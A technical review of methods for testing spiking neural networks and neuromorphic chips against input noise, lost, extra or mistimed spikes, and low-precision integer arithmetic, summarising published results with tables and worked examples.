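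Background activity and hot pixels are both simple to simulate. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) draws background activity at each time step from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random counts. For hot pixels, it sets randomly chosen pixels to 1 at every step. Background activity therefore varies from trial to trial, while hot pixels persist as device mismatch does. *Vmem-φ* (2026) adds four more corruptions, each at five severities: timing noise, a change in the overall event rate, events with the wrong sign, and regions of the image with no events.

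### Before or after conversion to spikes

Many recent networks use direct coding, in which the network receives the same pixel values at every time step and its first layer of neurons produces the spikes. If the tester adds noise to the image once, the error stays the same throughout the run, whereas drawing new noise at every step halves the error in the average input after four steps. Gaussian noise of 0.1 can therefore refer to quite different tests in two papers.

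A random rate code adds its own noise to the input. For the pixel with a brightness of 0.8 in the earlier example, the share of steps with a spike has a standard deviation of 0.14 over 8 steps. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the pixel raises this to about 0.17, an increase of a fifth. Over 100 steps, the encoder's standard deviation is only 0.04, and the same pixel noise nearly triples it to 0.11. The 8-step network will probably have the flatter degradation curve, simply because its input is already noisy before any pixel noise is added.

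Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, trace the common belief that spiking networks are more robust than non-spiking ones mainly to work with random spike encoding, which often noticeably lowers accuracy on clean inputs. That work mostly concerned inputs crafted to cause errors. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, add that the benefit varies with the number of time steps. To find out what the spiking neurons contribute, a tester should therefore use direct coding or give the non-spiking network the same randomly encoded input.

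Noise added after conversion deletes, adds or moves spikes in the encoded input. This is the natural point to add noise to event data, since the sensor itself produces the events.

### Strengths, and noise in training

The range of noise strengths should again cover what the real device produces, but published ranges differ widely. *Bina-Rep Event Frames* (2022) added background events amounting to between 0.5% and 3% of the original recording. *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added noise to between 10% and 50% of the pixels. These percentages measure different things, but on a sensor of 128 by 128 pixels, one spurious event at each of 10% of the pixels adds about 1,600 events per frame, so even the 10% level may be more noise than a working camera produces.

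*Analyzing Internal Activity and Robustness of SNNs Across Neuron Parameter Space* (2025) replaces the input frames of one sample with Gaussian noise, one randomly chosen frame at a time, until the network gives a wrong answer. This test uses no fixed list of noise strengths and gives a tolerance for each input, though a coarse one if the sample has only a few frames.

Most of these tests add noise only at test time, which measures the tolerance a network has without preparation. If the network also trained on noisy data, the result reflects that training too, so the training has to be reported. The fairest check for such a network uses a type of noise that was absent from training. Ordinary training techniques may also build some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues trained only on clean images, but for CIFAR-10 they also blended pairs of images and erased random patches, which may have had this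 effect.

### KvLIF: a neuron with a deeper reset

Yang and colleagues tested KvLIF, a modified leaky integrate-and-fire neuron modelled loosely on the potassium channels of biological neurons. They argue that reset by subtraction makes it easier for noise to trigger another spike, because the neuron keeps some potential after it fires. For example, if the threshold is 1 and half of the potential carries over to the next step, a neuron that reaches 1.4 spikes and keeps 0.4, of which 0.2 is left one step later. An input of 0.8 is then enough for another spike.

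KvLIF adds a second variable, K, which grows with the membrane potential and jumps by 1 at each spike. A larger K makes the reset deeper and weakens the next input by up to 5%. In the example, with the settings the researchers used for gesture data, the potential after the spike is about −0.41 instead of 0.4, and the next spike needs an input of about 1.25.

For images, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.20 to the test set and classified it with a spiking version of the image classifier ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. CLIF is an alternative neuron model with an additional membrane variable.

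| Neuron | Clean, 4 steps | Clean, 6 steps | Noise 0.04 | Noise 0.12 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reset by subtraction | 69.24 | 77.05 | 65.58 | 40.81 | 21.57 |
| Ordinary, reset to zero | 74.64 | 77.17 | 71.60 | 44.35 | 21.33 |
| CLIF | 77.00 | 78.36 | 75.57 | 60.71 | 29.93 |
| KvLIF | 77.76 | 79.30 | 76.10 | 63.03 | 33.32 |

KvLIF has the highest accuracy at every noise level, but part of its lead comes from higher clean accuracy. The paper does not give the number of time steps used in the noise test, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest four, because the neuron with reset by subtraction scored 90.65% at the weakest noise, close to its clean accuracy with four steps (91.54%) and well below that with six (94.09%). If so, KvLIF already led this neuron by 8.5 points on CIFAR-100 without noise, compared with 10.5 points at a noise of 0.04. At 0.12 the lead is 22 points,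 most of which comes from greater robustness. KvLIF's lead over CLIF at 0.12 is only 2.3 points.

The scale of the noise is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues normalise their images to unit variance but do not say whether they add the noise before or after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel values of CIFAR images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so noise of 0.20 is about four times as strong if they add it before normalising. The steep fall in accuracy suggests that they add it before.

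For event data, the researchers tested a spiking VGG-11 network on DVS-Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of 11 hand gestures. With noise on 10% of the pixels, the mildest level, KvLIF scored 93.75% and the ordinary neuron with reset by subtraction scored 90.63%. With noise on 50%, the harshest level, the scores were 75.69% and 66.32%. The paper gives the test set as 134 recordings, but the percentages match whole numbers of recordings only for a set of about 288. On that basis, the gap is nine recordings at 10% noise, which could be chance, and 27 at 50% noise, which is less likely to be chance.

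The ordinary neuron that resets to zero did much worse on gestures, scoring 77.78% at the mildest noise level, although it had beaten reset by subtraction on CIFAR-100 under mild noise. The reset rule that resists noise better on photographs evidently does not always do so on event data.

Missing events did less harm than extra ones. With half of the time steps blanked, KvLIF still scored 94.10% on gestures and the neuron that resets by subtraction scored 89.93%, but the neuron that resets to zero fell to 60.07%.

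All of these runs used one random seed. The researchers trained only their own neuron, KvLIF, with three seeds, and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Differences between seeds are often larger under noise, so KvLIF's half-point lead over CLIF at 0.04 is weak evidence that it is more robust. The ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of KvLIF at a time, also covered only clean data, so it does not show whether the deeper reset is what protects the network from noise.

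### Why a threshold both blocks and amplifies noise

A spiking neuron ignores any change in its potential that does not cross the threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the probability that Gaussian noise flips a neuron's output at one time step, from a spike to none or the reverse. In a compact form it is

P = Φ(−|V − V_th| / σ)

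where V is the membrane potential without noise, V_th is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the potential, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

With a threshold of 1 and noise with a σ of 0.1, a neuron at 0.7 flips with a probability of 0.13%, so the threshold blocks nearly all the noise. A neuron at 0.95 flips with a probability of 31%, and each flip changes the output by a whole spike, ten times the size of the noise. A non-spiking neuron that passes its input on unchanged would have an error of 0.1 in both cases.

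Whether the threshold reduces or amplifies noise depends on how many neurons have potentials near it. Suppose the potentials in a layer are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Averaging the formula over this range gives a flip probability of about 0.4σ, or 4% when σ is 0.1. The root-mean-square error in the output is then √0.04 = 0.2, twice the input noise. When σ is 0.01, the error is 0.06, six times the input noise. The layer reduces noise on average only when σ is above about 0.4, so the threshold helps least, relative to a non-spiking neuron, when the noise is small. Counting spikes over several steps, summing over many neurons, and training that keeps potentials away from the threshold all reduce the amplification.

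### How flips build up through the layers

A flipped spike is an error in the next layer's input and can push more neurons across their thresholds. Zhang and colleagues measured this in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Their flip rate is the share of neurons that switch between active (output above zero) and inactive (output of zero) when the noise is added. In the network with ordinary spikes, the flip rate rose markedly from layer to layer as the noise grew more severe. A non-spiking network of the same design had a much lower rate.

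Their remedy is a neuron that can send up to four spikes in one time step, depending on how far its potential exceeds the threshold. They combine it with a training penalty on large weights, because a flip has a larger effect when it passes through a large weight. The network with these burst neurons had a flip rate between those of the other two networks.

The flip rate makes burst neurons look somewhat more robust than they are. A burst neuron has four boundaries, one for each additional spike, but the measure counts only crossings between zero and one, so it misses a drop from four spikes to one. Accuracy is better evidence. When the researchers limited bursts to a single spike and kept everything else the same, average accuracy on CIFAR10-C fell by about one point, from 85.95% to 84.84%, and clean accuracy fell only from 96.25% to 96.08%.

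### Spiking against non-spiking networks

A fair comparison of noise robustness between spiking and non-spiking networks needs two networks with the same layers, the same training and nearly the same accuracy on clean inputs. Many published comparisons don't meet at least one of these conditions. *Dynamic Activation with Knowledge Distillation for Energy-Efficient Spiking NN Ensembles* (2025), for example, reports that a group of four small spiking networks resisted Gaussian noise better than two well-known non-spiking classifiers. The paper attributes this to each small network having fewer parameters and so overfitting less, which is unrelated to spiking.

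Zhang and colleagues come closest to a matched test. They trained spiking and non-spiking versions of the same designs on clean images and tested both versions on the corrupted sets. The spiking networks ran for four time steps. The last column shows the average over all corruption types and severities.

| Images and design | Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | Non-spiking | 95.84% | 84.71% |
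| | Ordinary spiking | 95.04% | 82.92% |
| | Burst spiking | 96.25% | 85.95% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Non-spiking | 69.76% | 34.41% |
| | Non-spiking, 8-bit signals | 68.05% | 30.07% |
| | Ordinary spiking | 63.18% | 24.34% |
| | Burst spiking | 69.92% | 31.58% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Non-spiking | 73.31% | 39.74% |
| | Burst spiking | 72.40% | 36.32% |

The ResNet-18 pair is the most informative because the burst and non-spiking networks score within 0.2 points of each other on clean images. On corrupted images, the non-spiking network leads by 2.8 points, and the burst network beats it only when the non-spiking network's internal signals are rounded to 8 bits. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the burst network leads by 1.2 points, while the ordinary spiking network is behind on both measures.

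Even this comparison has weaknesses. The researchers initialized the burst networks with weights from an earlier spiking network, an advantage the non-spiking networks apparently did not get. The standard deviations reported beside many scores measure the spread between corruption types, not between training runs, so a one-point lead on CIFAR-10 may disappear with retraining. On ImageNet, the burst network scored lower despite its head start, which makes that result more convincing. The evidence so far shows no general advantage for spiking networks under input noise, and ordinary spiking networks seem to be at a disadvantage.

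### Random noise and crafted inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to cause an error. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps.

Liu and colleagues prove how much more a crafted disturbance can change a network's output than random noise within the same limits. Let g be the change in the network's confidence in the right class per unit of change in one pixel value. For small ε, random errors between −ε and ε partly cancel, and the mean squared change in confidence is ε² · Σg² / 3. A crafted input makes all the changes add up, so the squared change is (ε · Σ|g|)². This is 3 times the random figure if only one pixel value matters, and 3n times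 if n pixel values matter equally. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio can reach 9,216. The crafted change in confidence is then 96 times as large as a typical random one, although no pixel value changes by more than ε in either case.

A network can therefore do well on corrupted images and fail under adversarial attack. The burst network scored 85.95% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but 13.23% after ten steps of projected gradient descent. The ranking of networks can also change between the two tests. The non-spiking network scored lower than the burst network on corrupted images (84.71%) but slightly higher under the ten-step attack (13.71%). Another spiking network in the study nearly matched the non-spiking one on corrupted images (84.08%) but scored only 8.04% under the attack.

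Success against an attack is also weak evidence about noise. Attacks need gradients, and a spike is a step with no useful slope, so the attacker substitutes a smooth curve. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one family of undefended spiking networks resisted attacks about as well as specially defended ones, probably because most of its input gradients are zero and give the attack little information. Random noise does not use gradients, so this protection does not apply to it.

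Spiking networks may also fail differently from other networks. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things in a picture. A non-spiking detector lost 99.6% of its boxes. A spiking one, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes while its accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042, so nearly every remaining box was wrong. A monitor that watches for a sudden drop in detections would catch the first failure much more easily than the second. Three other spiking detectors lost most of their boxes, and EMS-YOLO lost 89% of its boxes under a stronger attack. The effect may be peculiar to EMS-YOLO, but a tester who is already measuring accuracy under random noise can check for it in the same noise tests by recording how many detections remain as well as how many are right.

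## Testing with lost, extra and shifted spikes

Input noise enters a network only at its first layer, but spikes can be lost, falsely added or randomly shifted in time between any two layers. These errors can occur because spikes travel from neuron to neuron, often over shared wires. Researchers call them deletion, insertion and jitter, respectively.

### How chips lose, add and delay spikes

Most neuromorphic chips transmit a spike as a short digital message containing the address of the neuron that fired. When many neurons fire at once, their messages queue for the same wires, so some arrive late and others may be lost.

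In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) describe such a queue on the BrainScaleS wafer system, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2. Up to 64 neurons share one bus, which accepts a spike every 10 nanoseconds in a fixed order of priority. If all 64 fire together, the last spike waits about 0.63 microseconds. The system runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so this wait is 6.3 milliseconds in the emulated network's time scale. The ordinary delay between neurons in that network is only 1.2 to 2.2 milliseconds. The circuit may discard some spikes if, in biological time, the 64 neurons together exceed 10,000 spikes per second for longer than 6.4 milliseconds.

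*Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) measured spike loss on the link that brings spikes to the wafer. Evenly spaced spikes all arrived until their rate exceeded the link's maximum throughput. Some randomly timed spikes were lost from about 1.6 kHz in biological time, because spikes that came close together sometimes overflowed the buffer.

On the digital SpiNNaker system, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2, the router drops a message when its path stays blocked. *SpiNNTools* (2018) describes software that captures the dropped message and sends it again later, so the message is delayed instead of deleted. The hardware can hold only one dropped message, so if the router drops another before the software has collected the first, the later message is lost. The software counts these losses and reports them after the run, so a tester can roughly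 estimate the deletion rate under a real workload.

Inserted spikes come mainly from analog neurons, which can fire without enough input because of noise or a low threshold. Analog noise also causes jitter. *DelGrad* (2024) reports that the same neuron on the same chip spikes at slightly different times when given the same input again. The paper simulates this by adding a random offset to each threshold, because the resulting shift in spike time depends heavily on how fast the membrane potential is rising. A threshold error of 0.02 moves the spike by 0.2 steps if the potential rises by 0.1 per step, but by 2 steps if it rises by only 0.01 per step.

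### Injecting the errors layer by layer

In software, the spikes of one layer form a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each neuron and a column for each time step. The tester runs the first layer, alters its grid, feeds the altered grid to the second layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. Deletion changes each 1 to a 0 with probability p, and insertion changes each 0 to a 1 with a separate probability. For jitter, the tester draws a shift for each spike from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, rounds it to a whole number of time steps, and moves the spike by that amount.

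As with the other disturbances, the tester runs the test at several strengths. For example, *Dynamical Alignment* (2025) deleted spikes in three hidden layers with probabilities from 0 to 0.8 and ran the test ten times at each probability.

The results depend considerably on how the noise level is defined. In a grid of 1,000 neurons and 100 steps with spikes in 5% of the positions, a deletion probability of 10% removes about 500 spikes, but an insertion probability of 10% adds about 9,500 because it applies to all 95,000 silent positions. Insertion is clearer when stated as a percentage of the original spikes.

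Rounding spike times to whole steps weakens mild jitter. At a σ of 0.5 steps, about two thirds of the spikes do not move. Strong jitter also deletes spikes, because two that land on the same position merge into one. A tester can move a spike to an earlier step only if the spikes for all steps have already been computed. In a recurrent network, each step depends on the one before, so the test can include only delays, which queues on a chip also cause.

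The effect of deleting spikes depends on which layers lose them as well as on the deletion probability. If each layer's output is proportional to its input, deleting 10% of the spikes after each of ten layers leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the signal, compared with 90% if spikes are deleted only at the input.

The standard method deletes each spike independently, but a full bus or buffer loses spikes in clusters, during the busiest moments of the input. A more realistic test would limit the number of spikes per time step and delete only the excess.

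### One value under each code

Suppose one neuron sends a value over 100 time steps, either as 20 spikes in a rate code or as a single spike at step 30 in a first-spike code.

| Error | 20 spikes | One spike at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of spikes deleted | 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 | Correct nine times in ten, missing one time in ten |
| False spike with probability 1% at each silent step | 20.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 | A false spike comes first 25% of the time |
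| Jitter with a σ of 2 steps | 20, or slightly fewer if spikes merge | Typically off by 2% of the window |

The standard deviation in the first row is √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the tester knows the deletion rate, dividing the receiving weights by 0.9 restores the average to 20 and raises the standard deviation to 1.5. The same correction does not help the first-spike code, because it cannot recover the missing value and it makes the nine values that arrive 11% too large.

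Inserted spikes are especially harmful to small values in first-spike coding, because those values are encoded as late spikes. For a spike at step 80, the chance that a false spike comes first rises to 55%.

Jitter doesn't change the number of spikes, but their timing may still matter because the receiving neuron leaks. The two-synapse neuron in the first section lost half its output when a single input spike arrived one step late. Rate-coded networks tolerate jitter because each neuron sums many spikes, some early and some late.

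### Codes in deep networks

In *Noise-Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks with Temporal Information*, Park, Lee and Yoon (2021) compared neural codes in deep networks. They converted trained non-spiking networks, including the 16-layer image classifier VGG16, into spiking ones, then deleted spikes and jittered their timing without retraining the networks.

Without correction, every code scored below 40% on CIFAR-10 once the deletion probability exceeded 0.4. The first-spike code tolerated deletion best, contrary to what the example above suggests. Park and colleagues attribute this to dropout in the original training. Losing a neuron's only spike has the same effect as switching the neuron off, which the network had already learned to handle. With a rate code, deletion shrinks almost every value a little, and dropout does not prepare a network for that.

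They then increased the weights to compensate for the lost spikes, and the order reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. In the last row, each neuron sends a short group of spikes instead of a single spike, starting at the time of its first spike. The burst code carries values in the intervals between spikes.

| Code | Clean | 20% deleted | 50% deleted | 80% deleted | Jitter, σ = 1 | Jitter, σ = 2 |
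|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 92.15 | 90.68 | 77.95 | 11.82 | hardly affected | hardly affected |
| Burst | 92.21 | 90.79 | 78.17 | 14.49 | 90.61 | 37.62 |
| First spike | 92.21 | 89.50 | 50.99 | 10.06 | 87.86 | 16.99 |
| First group of spikes | 89.16 | 90.28 | 89.95 | 38.38 | 86.58 | 40.01 |

Jitter of two steps ruined the first-spike network, although the network ran for 108 steps. The rate-coded network was more tolerant but used about 190 times as many spikes. Sending a short group of spikes instead of one took less than five times as many spikes and made the network far more tolerant of deletion, but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

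The deletion results are probably optimistic. Park and colleagues set the weight correction in proportion to the deletion probability, which requires knowing the rate of loss. On a chip that loses spikes only when traffic is heavy, no single correction would be right. The results also vary widely between tasks. At 50% deletion, the corrected first-spike network scored 98.26% on handwritten digits but 1.35% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

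More recent hardware tests show how much a first-spike code gains from redundancy. Lee, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs*, ran a first-spike digit classifier on an FPGA, a digital chip whose circuits the user can configure. Its accuracy was 87.40% with all input spikes, 86.31% with a quarter dropped, 82.38% with half dropped and 69.74% with three quarters dropped. The classifier has 784 inputs and 15 output neurons for each digit, so no single spike determines the answer. It also has only one layer of weights, so errors cannot build up from layer to layer as they do in VGG16. Without dropped spikes, five runs over the 10,000 test images gave identical predictions, as expected from a digital chip.

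*Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability* tested a code with at most one spike per neuron on the analog neurons of DYNAP-SE chips. A decoder reads each spike's time relative to the population's median spike time, so a delay common to all neurons cancels out. The researchers added jitter of up to 1 millisecond to the chip's output spikes and, in a separate test, deleted some of them. Populations of 128 neurons tolerated deletion better than populations of 16, and training the decoder on data with jitter made it more robust to jitter.

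### What a trained network relies on

An input may carry information in both the number and the timing of its spikes, so it is often unclear which a trained network uses. Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, investigated this with spoken digits converted to spikes, comparing spiking networks with a simple non-spiking network that received only the spike counts. If jittering the spike times lowers a spiking network's accuracy to that of the non-spiking network, the spiking network has lost whatever it gained from timing.

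The effect of jitter depended on whether spikes moved independently or together. When every spike moved independently, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, the spiking network still scored more than 10% above the baseline. When all spikes from an input neuron moved by the same random amount, drawn with the same standard deviation, accuracy dropped to the baseline. This second test preserved the intervals within each neuron's spike train, so the network must have relied mostly on timing between neurons. A fixed wiring delay on a chip would cause this more harmful kind of shift, but many jitter tests include only independent shifts. Deleting spikes reduced accuracy the most, to below the baseline, because it removes both count and timing information.

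The effect of congestion on a chip also depends on the code. *Mapping of Local and Global Synapses on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) placed networks on a chip so as to reduce distortion of the intervals between spikes. A 20% reduction improved a timing-coded heartbeat estimator by more than 5%, while three rate-coded applications barely improved. A tester can therefore spend less effort on jitter if the network has been shown to use a rate code.

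Some networks also learn transmission delays, so that spikes sent at different times arrive together. In *DelRec*, Queant, Rançon and colleagues (2025) compared learned delays with fixed random ones in recurrent networks that recognise human activities. Learned delays helped when random time steps were missing from the input. Under jitter, they helped if each neuron had a single delay for all its connections, but did harm if each connection had its own. They suspect that separate delays tune the network more finely to exact arrival times, which helps only when those times are accurate.

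Habashy, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to time*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find weights, delays and time constants for networks of seven to nine neurons that compute logical functions such as XOR. They added false spikes to the input and jittered the real ones during evolution, so the results measure how well the networks could adapt to noise, not how they respond to unfamiliar noise. Networks that could change only delays and time constants were the least robust. The three types with adjustable weights performed about equally well, with slight signs that adjustable delays help against jitter and adjustable time constants against false spikes. Results from such small networks are of little use for predicting how a classifier with thousands of neurons would behave.

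### A solver that makes up for lost spikes

The networks discussed so far only pass spikes forward, with no feedback to detect lost ones. In *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, Theilman and Aimone (2026) tested a network with feedback, which tolerated far greater losses. Their network solves partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat vary over space. The finite element method, a standard way to solve these equations, divides the region into a mesh and turns the equation into a large linear system, Ax = b, with one unknown for each mesh node.

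In the spiking version, each mesh node has its own group of neurons. Each spike moves the estimate of that node's value up or down by a fixed amount, and the estimate decays between spikes:

dx/dt = −λx + Γs(t)

Here x contains the estimates, λ is the decay rate, s(t) contains the spikes, and the matrix Γ records which estimate each neuron moves and in which direction. The weights between neurons are proportional to ΓᵀAΓ. With these weights, the estimates approximately follow dx/dt = b − Ax, so they stop changing when they solve Ax = b. A missing spike leaves an error in its estimate, so b − Ax stays nonzero and the neurons keep firing until they have corrected the error.

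Theilman and Aimone solved a Poisson equation on a square and measured the error relative to a conventional solver, averaged over five trials. In one experiment, they silenced each neuron with a fixed probability before the run. With 16 neurons per node, the network tolerated the loss of up to 32% of its neurons before the error rose significantly. The remaining neurons compensated by firing faster, until some would have needed to spike more than once per time step. Networks with more neurons per node tolerated more losses.

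When 50% of neurons failed, the overall error was large but came from a few nodes that had lost too many neurons by chance. Suppose each node has eight neurons that push its estimate up and eight that push it down. The chance that all the neurons in either group fail is roughly 1 in 4,500 when 32% of neurons fail, and 1 in 128 when half fail. At the higher failure rate, a mesh with thousands of nodes would have dozens of damaged nodes.

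In the other experiment, each spike had a fixed probability of reaching none of its targets, drawn afresh at each time step. The network tolerated the loss of up to about 90% of its spikes, but the criterion was lenient because Theilman and Aimone counted any error within an order of magnitude of the original as no appreciable loss of accuracy. A user who needs the original precision would have to use the error curve to find a lower limit. The network probably tolerates dropped spikes better than silent neurons because a neuron that loses one spike can send another, whereas a silent neuron sends none for the whole run.

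The researchers attribute the robustness to the way neurons in a group represent a value together, which they do by inhibiting one another when they spike. The researchers expect first-spike codes to be brittle because each neuron represents its own value. Results from Lee and colleagues' classifier suggest that this brittleness depends on how many neurons contribute to an answer.

The 90% figure applies only to this algorithm. Theilman and Aimone tested one equation and two group sizes, did not model a particular chip, and left out insertion, jitter and analog noise. They do not expect every spiking algorithm to share this tolerance, and they regard the robustness of spiking networks for artificial intelligence as an open question. Their test also removed each dropped spike for all its receivers at once. On a chip that sends separate copies, one copy may arrive while another is lost. The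 neurons would then correct a different estimate from the one the user reads, which is probably a harder case.

### Timing across sixteen silicon neurons

Injected jitter is realistic only if its size matches the timing error of the hardware, and in an analog neuron that error depends on the input. Mendolia and Franci (2026), in *Input-driven timing reliability in mismatched neuromorphic neurons*, measured this dependence on 16 physical neurons with large mismatch. They gave all 16 the same input and compared the spike trains using the SPIKE-distance, a measure of how far apart in time the spikes of two trains are. Their reliability score is one minus this distance, so 1 means perfect synchrony.

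Under a constant input, each neuron fired at its own rate, and the spike trains drifted apart. Timing was worse when the rates differed more. Under a fluctuating input, the same neurons fired at nearly the same moments, both across trials and as a group, with no calibration. Mendolia and Franci explain that a constant input makes each neuron oscillate at a rate set by its own circuit, whereas a sharp change in the input pushes all the neurons across the threshold together. Fluctuations of roughly 10 to 100 Hz worked best for neurons that fire single spikes, and 1 to 10 Hz for neurons that fire in bursts.

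A jitter level measured under constant input may therefore be far too pessimistic for a network that processes sound or vibration, but about right for direct coding, where the input is constant.

Mendolia and Franci's measurements are too limited to support their conclusion that spike timing is more robust than spike rate under mismatch. All 16 neurons received the same input, and similar responses counted as good performance, whereas neurons in a working network receive different inputs and have to respond differently. The neurons also performed no task, and the researchers leave comparing the accuracy of rate and timing codes to future work.

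## Testing at low numerical precision

Even if a digital neuromorphic chip delivers every spike on time, it runs a slightly different network from the one its user trained. Training software usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas these chips store weights, membrane potentials, leaks and thresholds as short integers. SynSense's Xylo uses 8 bits for a weight, 16 for a membrane potential or a threshold, and 4 for a leak, according to *Deployment Pipeline from Rockpool to Xylo for Edge Computing* (2024).

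Rounding takes less computation to test than other disturbances. It is the same on every run and every copy of a digital chip, so one pass through the test set gives the accuracy. Only the training needs repeating, from several random starting points. Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeQ*, round the weights alone, then the membrane potentials alone, then both, which makes it easy to trace a loss of accuracy to its source. Weights stay fixed during a run, but the chip updates and rounds the potentials at every time step, so an error can carry into the next step and grow, as Smith, Whitehill and Ganji (2026) point out in *Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Accuracy*.

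### How large a rounding error is

If the 2^b levels of a b-bit number lie evenly between w_min and w_max, the distance between neighbours is the rounding step

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / (2^b − 1)

Rounding to the nearest level changes a value by at most Δ/2, where Δ is the step between levels. If the values are spread evenly within each step, every error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 is equally likely, and the standard deviation of the error is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

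For 4-bit weights between −1 and 1, the step size Δ is 2/15 = 0.133 and the typical rounding error is 0.038. In the two-synapse neuron from the first section, the weights 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.733 and 0.467, and the neuron still fires at steps 3 and 6. With 3 bits, Δ is 0.286, the weights become 0.714 and 0.429, and the second spike disappears.

Unlike mismatch, this error does not scale with the weight. An error of 0.038 is 5% of a weight of 0.7 but 77% of a weight of 0.05, so rounding distorts small weights most. Rounding errors partly cancel across synapses, but the sum of 100 active 4-bit weights still has an error of about 0.38, more than a third of a threshold of 1.

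The range of the weights matters as much as the number of bits. Smith and colleagues trained an 18-layer spiking network on CIFAR-100 with 4-bit weights, once with levels between −1 and 1 and once with levels between −10 and 10. Accuracy was 73.9% with the narrow range and 64.1% with the wide one. In the wide range, the levels are 1.33 apart and those nearest to zero are ±0.67, so every weight between 0 and 1.33 becomes 0.67.

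The leak is often the most coarsely rounded number. Many chips avoid multiplication by shifting the potential k bits to the right, which divides it by 2^k and drops the remainder. They then subtract the result from the potential. The fraction β of the potential that carries over to the next step can then only be 1 − 2^(−k), so a network trained with a β of 0.9 has to run at 0.875 or 0.9375. This changes its time constant from 9.5 steps to 7.5 or 15.5. At 0.875, the two-synapse neuron loses its second spike even if its weights are exact.

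### The leak that stalls

Shifting also causes a problem that ordinary neural networks do not have. Zhang (2026), in *Integer-State Dynamics of Quantized Spiking Neural Networks for Efficient Hardware Acceleration*, writes the update as

V(t+1) = V(t) − (V(t) >> k) + I(t)

where V is the integer potential, I is the weighted input and >> k is the shift. Let k be 4. A potential of 16 shifted by 4 bits is 1, so the next potential is 15. But 15 shifted by 4 bits is 0, so the leak removes nothing and the potential stays at 15 until new input arrives. The neuron keeps input that it should have forgotten long ago.

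Designers have known about this problem for years. *POPPINS* (2022), which describes a digital chip with 8-bit membrane potentials, calls it "decay fatigue" and prevents it by making the leak remove at least one unit per step. *Neural and Synaptic Array Transceiver* (2017) uses a shift operation for the same purpose. Intel's Loihi works differently. Nengo's code for preparing networks for Loihi multiplies the potential by the carry-over fraction and rounds the result towards zero, so 15 becomes 14. The table follows a potential of 20 under each rule when no input arrives and β is 0.9375.

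| Steps without input | Exact leak | Plain shift | Shift that removes at least 1 | Multiply and round towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Neither fix reproduces the exact leak. Both make small potentials fall linearly and reach zero too early, especially in slow neurons. Xylo's largest shift is 15 bits, which should give a time constant of 32,768 steps, but according to its specifications such time constants are subject to linear decay. A 15-bit shift turns every positive signed 16-bit number into 0, so presumably only the minimum step is left. At one unit per step, a potential of 1,000 would reach zero after 1,000 steps, whereas an exact leak would have removed 3%.

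The effect of a stalled leak depends on the threshold. If the largest weight is 0.7 and the chip stores it as 127, a threshold of 1 becomes 181, and a leftover potential of 15 is 8% of the threshold. With a threshold in the tens of thousands, the same leftover would be negligible. A 4-bit potential never exceeds 15, so with a shift of 4 a positive potential would not leak at all. Only positive potentials stall, because shifting a signed integer in the usual binary format rounds down. Shifting −1 by 4 bits still gives −1, so a negative potential returns all the way to zero. A stalled leak therefore tends to make neurons fire too often.

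These errors build up over long inputs. *HyVox* (2026), which runs a spiking network for voice processing over windows of 293 time steps, identifies the accumulating error as the difference between the chip's leak and the floating-point leak. Running an image network for four steps hardly tests the leak.

### Rounding errors act through spikes

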